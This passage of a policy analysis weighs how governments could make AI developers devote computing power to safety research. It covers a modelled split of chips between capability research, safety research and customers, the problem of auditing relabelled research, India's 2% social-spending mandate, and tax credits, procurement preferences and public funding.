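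If the minimum defined safety broadly enough to include routine testing, OpenAI could have closed the Superalignment team and still complied. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about controlling future ones.

### Who gives up the computing power

Unless a developer has idle chips, a required minimum of safety research takes computing power from either capability research or customers. Gan's model compares these two options. It follows a single developer from when AI fully automates coding to when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes the developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

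Safety research builds up knowledge, which lowers the risk of losing control of AI at every later stage. If s is the percentage of computing power that goes to safety, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to:

½ + ½√(s/5)

The first half stands for what the developer learns without dedicated computing power, for example by studying models in use. The second half has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

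Taking chips from customers immediately reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking them from capability research instead leaves more time to learn about safety before each new capability arrives, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips freed when capability research is finished.

In the main scenario, which source of chips harms customers less depends on how much of the developer's computing power they could use after that point. Above 63.5%, delay harms customers so much that they should give up the chips now. Below that, some should also come from capability research. The table shows some of the results. Each of the three policies reduces customers' total service over the 18 months by 11.5%.

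| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Modelled risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Capability research gives up a constant share, if customers cannot use the freed chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |
| Customers give up more at the start | 50% | Over a third at first, 5% from halfway | The rest | 51% |

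Both constant-share policies would redirect research. Safety's share of research computing would rise from 9% to 23% if the chips were taken from customers, and to 26% if they were taken from capability research. Starting with a large safety effort works best because early knowledge reduces all later risk, and because customers lose less while models are still relatively weak.

The fall from 75% to 51% follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the productivity of safety research to fit another of that group's guesses. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version where the danger continues, the constant customer-funded policy lowers the risk only from 99.98% to 99.25%.

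The answer about who should give up chips is also sensitive to capability research's starting share of computing power. If that share were more than 64% instead of 50%, capability research would be the better source of chips however many chips customers could use. Gan calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that the company should slow capability research. But the 73% includes spending on free users and Anthropic's internal use of its models, so the share for research could be below 64%.

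### Deciding what counts as safety research

Gan assumes that a regulator can see how a developer uses its chips and enforce the split. The main practical objection to a minimum share is that regulators may not be able to do this, because developers could relabel existing work as safety research, especially since much research improves both safety and capability.

One answer is to put inspectors inside the companies. The Carnegie Endowment counts only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a fairly small group of experts could cover them all. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could check that the work is about safety and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models. They would then adjust the minimum accordingly. This would require a lot of judgment, but an auditor who could read the code and talk to the researchers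 would at least notice if a company had relabelled a product team as a safety team.

Tracking computing power is most useful for the simpler task of distinguishing research from serving customers. Cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, as Gan notes, but the same training job could be for either safety or capability research. Even the detailed logging system that Dean and Larsen propose might misclassify about 6% of computing power. An error that large could cancel out a 5% minimum, but not a 25% minimum.

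The AI Futures Project would rely mainly on compulsory publication to discourage capability research disguised as safety work. Companies could withhold some code by prior agreement, for instance if it would reveal a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for more exceptions, but the auditors would have to make sure that any capability progress was still published. Publication would also ease the free-rider problem, since every developer would have to contribute findings that the others could use. However, some safety work could be dangerous to publish even if it is valuable to developers, such as a study of how to get a model to design a pathogen.

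None of these checks ensures the research is good. A minimum measured in chips also favours experiments that use many chips over work that mainly needs people. If Tadepalli's formula for AI research applied to safety, giving a team five times the computing power without more staff or AI agents would only about double its rate of progress. A company rushing to comply could rerun old experiments on a larger scale and publish the results.

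Some of the systems needed for inspection may soon exist. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. According to Gan, independent auditors will assess the companies' controls and a board committee will oversee the results. The accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

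### India's 2% rule

India has tested a spending minimum on thousands of companies. Its Companies Act of 2013 required firms above a certain size or profit to spend at least 2% of their average profits over the previous three years on social causes, such as education, health and the environment, or explain why they had spent less. Firms that did neither faced a fine of 10,000 rupees, about $150, plus 1,000 rupees for each further day.

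The law made social spending much more common among companies. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) found that the proportion reporting any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points more among companies the law covered than among those it did not.

They also studied 55 of India's 100 largest companies, for which they had figures from just before and just after the rule took effect:

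| Spending before the rule | Companies | Share of profit before | Share of profit after | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | +8.5 billion rupees |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | −3.4 billion rupees |

Total spending rose, but the most generous companies cut back towards the minimum. With only ten companies in that group and no comparable firms outside the law, the cutbacks could have been chance. Dharmapala and Khanna therefore checked whether companies were drifting back to the typical level of about 1%. Companies that started between 1% and 2% spent more after the rule, which doesn't fit that explanation, and many companies ended up at almost exactly 2%.

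Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that companies that had spent voluntarily before the law cut back afterwards. An earlier version of their study put the fall at 67%, according to Columbia Business School, compared with roughly a fifth among the ten large companies.

One explanation is reputation. Before the law, a company could stand out by spending 3% or 4%. Once everyone had to spend 2%, standing out became more expensive and some companies stopped trying. Companies may also have started treating 2% as a target, or managers may have lost interest in giving once it was compulsory. One Indian executive said board discussions were now "not about what we do, but does it count as CSR", meaning corporate social responsibility (Columbia Business School). An AI developer could easily start asking whether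 its research counts towards a mandate in the same way.

A developer that already exceeded a safety minimum might cut back, as the ten Indian companies did. Suppose the government sets a minimum of 5% of computing power, and the leading developer, which has 100 units, reduces the share it uses for safety research from 8% to 6%. Three smaller developers with 15 units each raise their shares from 1% to 5%. Together they add 1.8 units of safety research, but the leader cuts 2, so the total falls. The loss would be worse if the leader's researchers were also the most skilled.

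The parallel is imperfect because safety research can help a developer release a model, while a donation to a school does little for a cement company's product. India's rule was also weak, since companies could explain why they had not spent the money instead of spending it. Companies are most likely to cut back when the minimum is close to what the leaders already spend, as the AI Futures Project's starting level of 5% would be. A 25% minimum would be far above current levels, so hardly any company would have room to cut back.

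### Tax credits

Rewarding spending above the minimum would give a leading developer a reason not to cut its spending to that level. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes a broader case for rewards, including tax credits for safety research. He argues that rewards are politically easier than mandates in the United States and add no compliance costs. They would also help develop safety methods that later mandates could require. His claim that rewards are politically easier looked stronger in April 2026 than after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a model that June.

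Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, he writes, but the credit changed where they spent additional money. Hundreds of new drugs followed, but the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit was not solely responsible. Officials could also define a rare disease by counting patients, usually fewer than 200,000 in the United States, but they have no equally simple test for safety research.

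Arbel acknowledges this problem and would use audits to deal with it. He also thinks companies would have little reason to divert a modest subsidy into capability research, because they already invest so heavily in it. But a company could relabel part of its existing research as safety research and claim the credit for it without diverting any money.

Evidence from China suggests a serious risk that companies will relabel other spending as research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a large tax cut for companies whose research spending passed a set share of sales. Reported research spending rose, but they estimated that relabelling accounted for about a quarter of the reported total. They found that a threshold worked better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling was common.

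A credit can also pay for research that would have happened anyway. If a developer already spends $500 million on safety research and a 20% credit leads it to spend another $50 million, the government pays $110 million, of which $100 million goes to research the developer was already funding. Rewarding only increases in spending would be cheaper, but a fast-growing developer would qualify without changing its priorities. Basing the credit on safety's share of research would be better, provided auditors could measure that share.

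Developers may not owe enough tax to benefit from a tax credit for safety research. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A company without taxable profits can't use an ordinary credit until it owes tax, so the government might have to pay the credit in cash.

### Procurement and public funding

Governments can also reward safety as customers. Arbel suggests giving developers with strong safety records priority in federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Private customers could get a tax credit of, say, 10% when they buy certified AI services. If they spent $10 billion a year on one developer's certified models, the credit would save them $1 billion a year, giving the developer a strong incentive to certify its models.

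But these preferences reward certification, so their effect depends on how good the certification test is. Arbel wants certification to cover resistance to deception and the interpretability of a model's reasoning, which nobody can yet test reliably. If officials used standard benchmarks instead, developers would mainly work on passing them. Arbel's proposed public safety leaderboard would also depend on the quality of its tests, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks largely track capability.

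He also proposes a presidential medal for breakthroughs, which recipients could accept only if they published some of their safety methods or tools. He would make developers license patented methods to competitors for a modest fee, which would let inventors keep more of the benefit than American carmakers did when they agreed to share their pollution-control patents in 1955.

Public funding avoids most of the labelling problem because the government can choose the projects itself. It could pay universities and nonprofits to study questions that developers neglect, and require them to publish the results. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of funding safety research through a tax on the specialised chips that AI developers use. For scale, a 1% levy on Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure would have raised $188 million in the first nine months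 of 2026.

Publicly funding outside safety research would not count as redirection, since the developers' own research priorities would stay the same. It could still produce more safety research than a mandatory minimum that companies met largely by relabelling existing work. Outside researchers would need access to the most capable models, which only the developers can provide, and they would compete with the developers for the same few experts. Goolsbee found that government research money partly goes into higher salaries, so the first few years of funding might buy less new research than the budget suggests.
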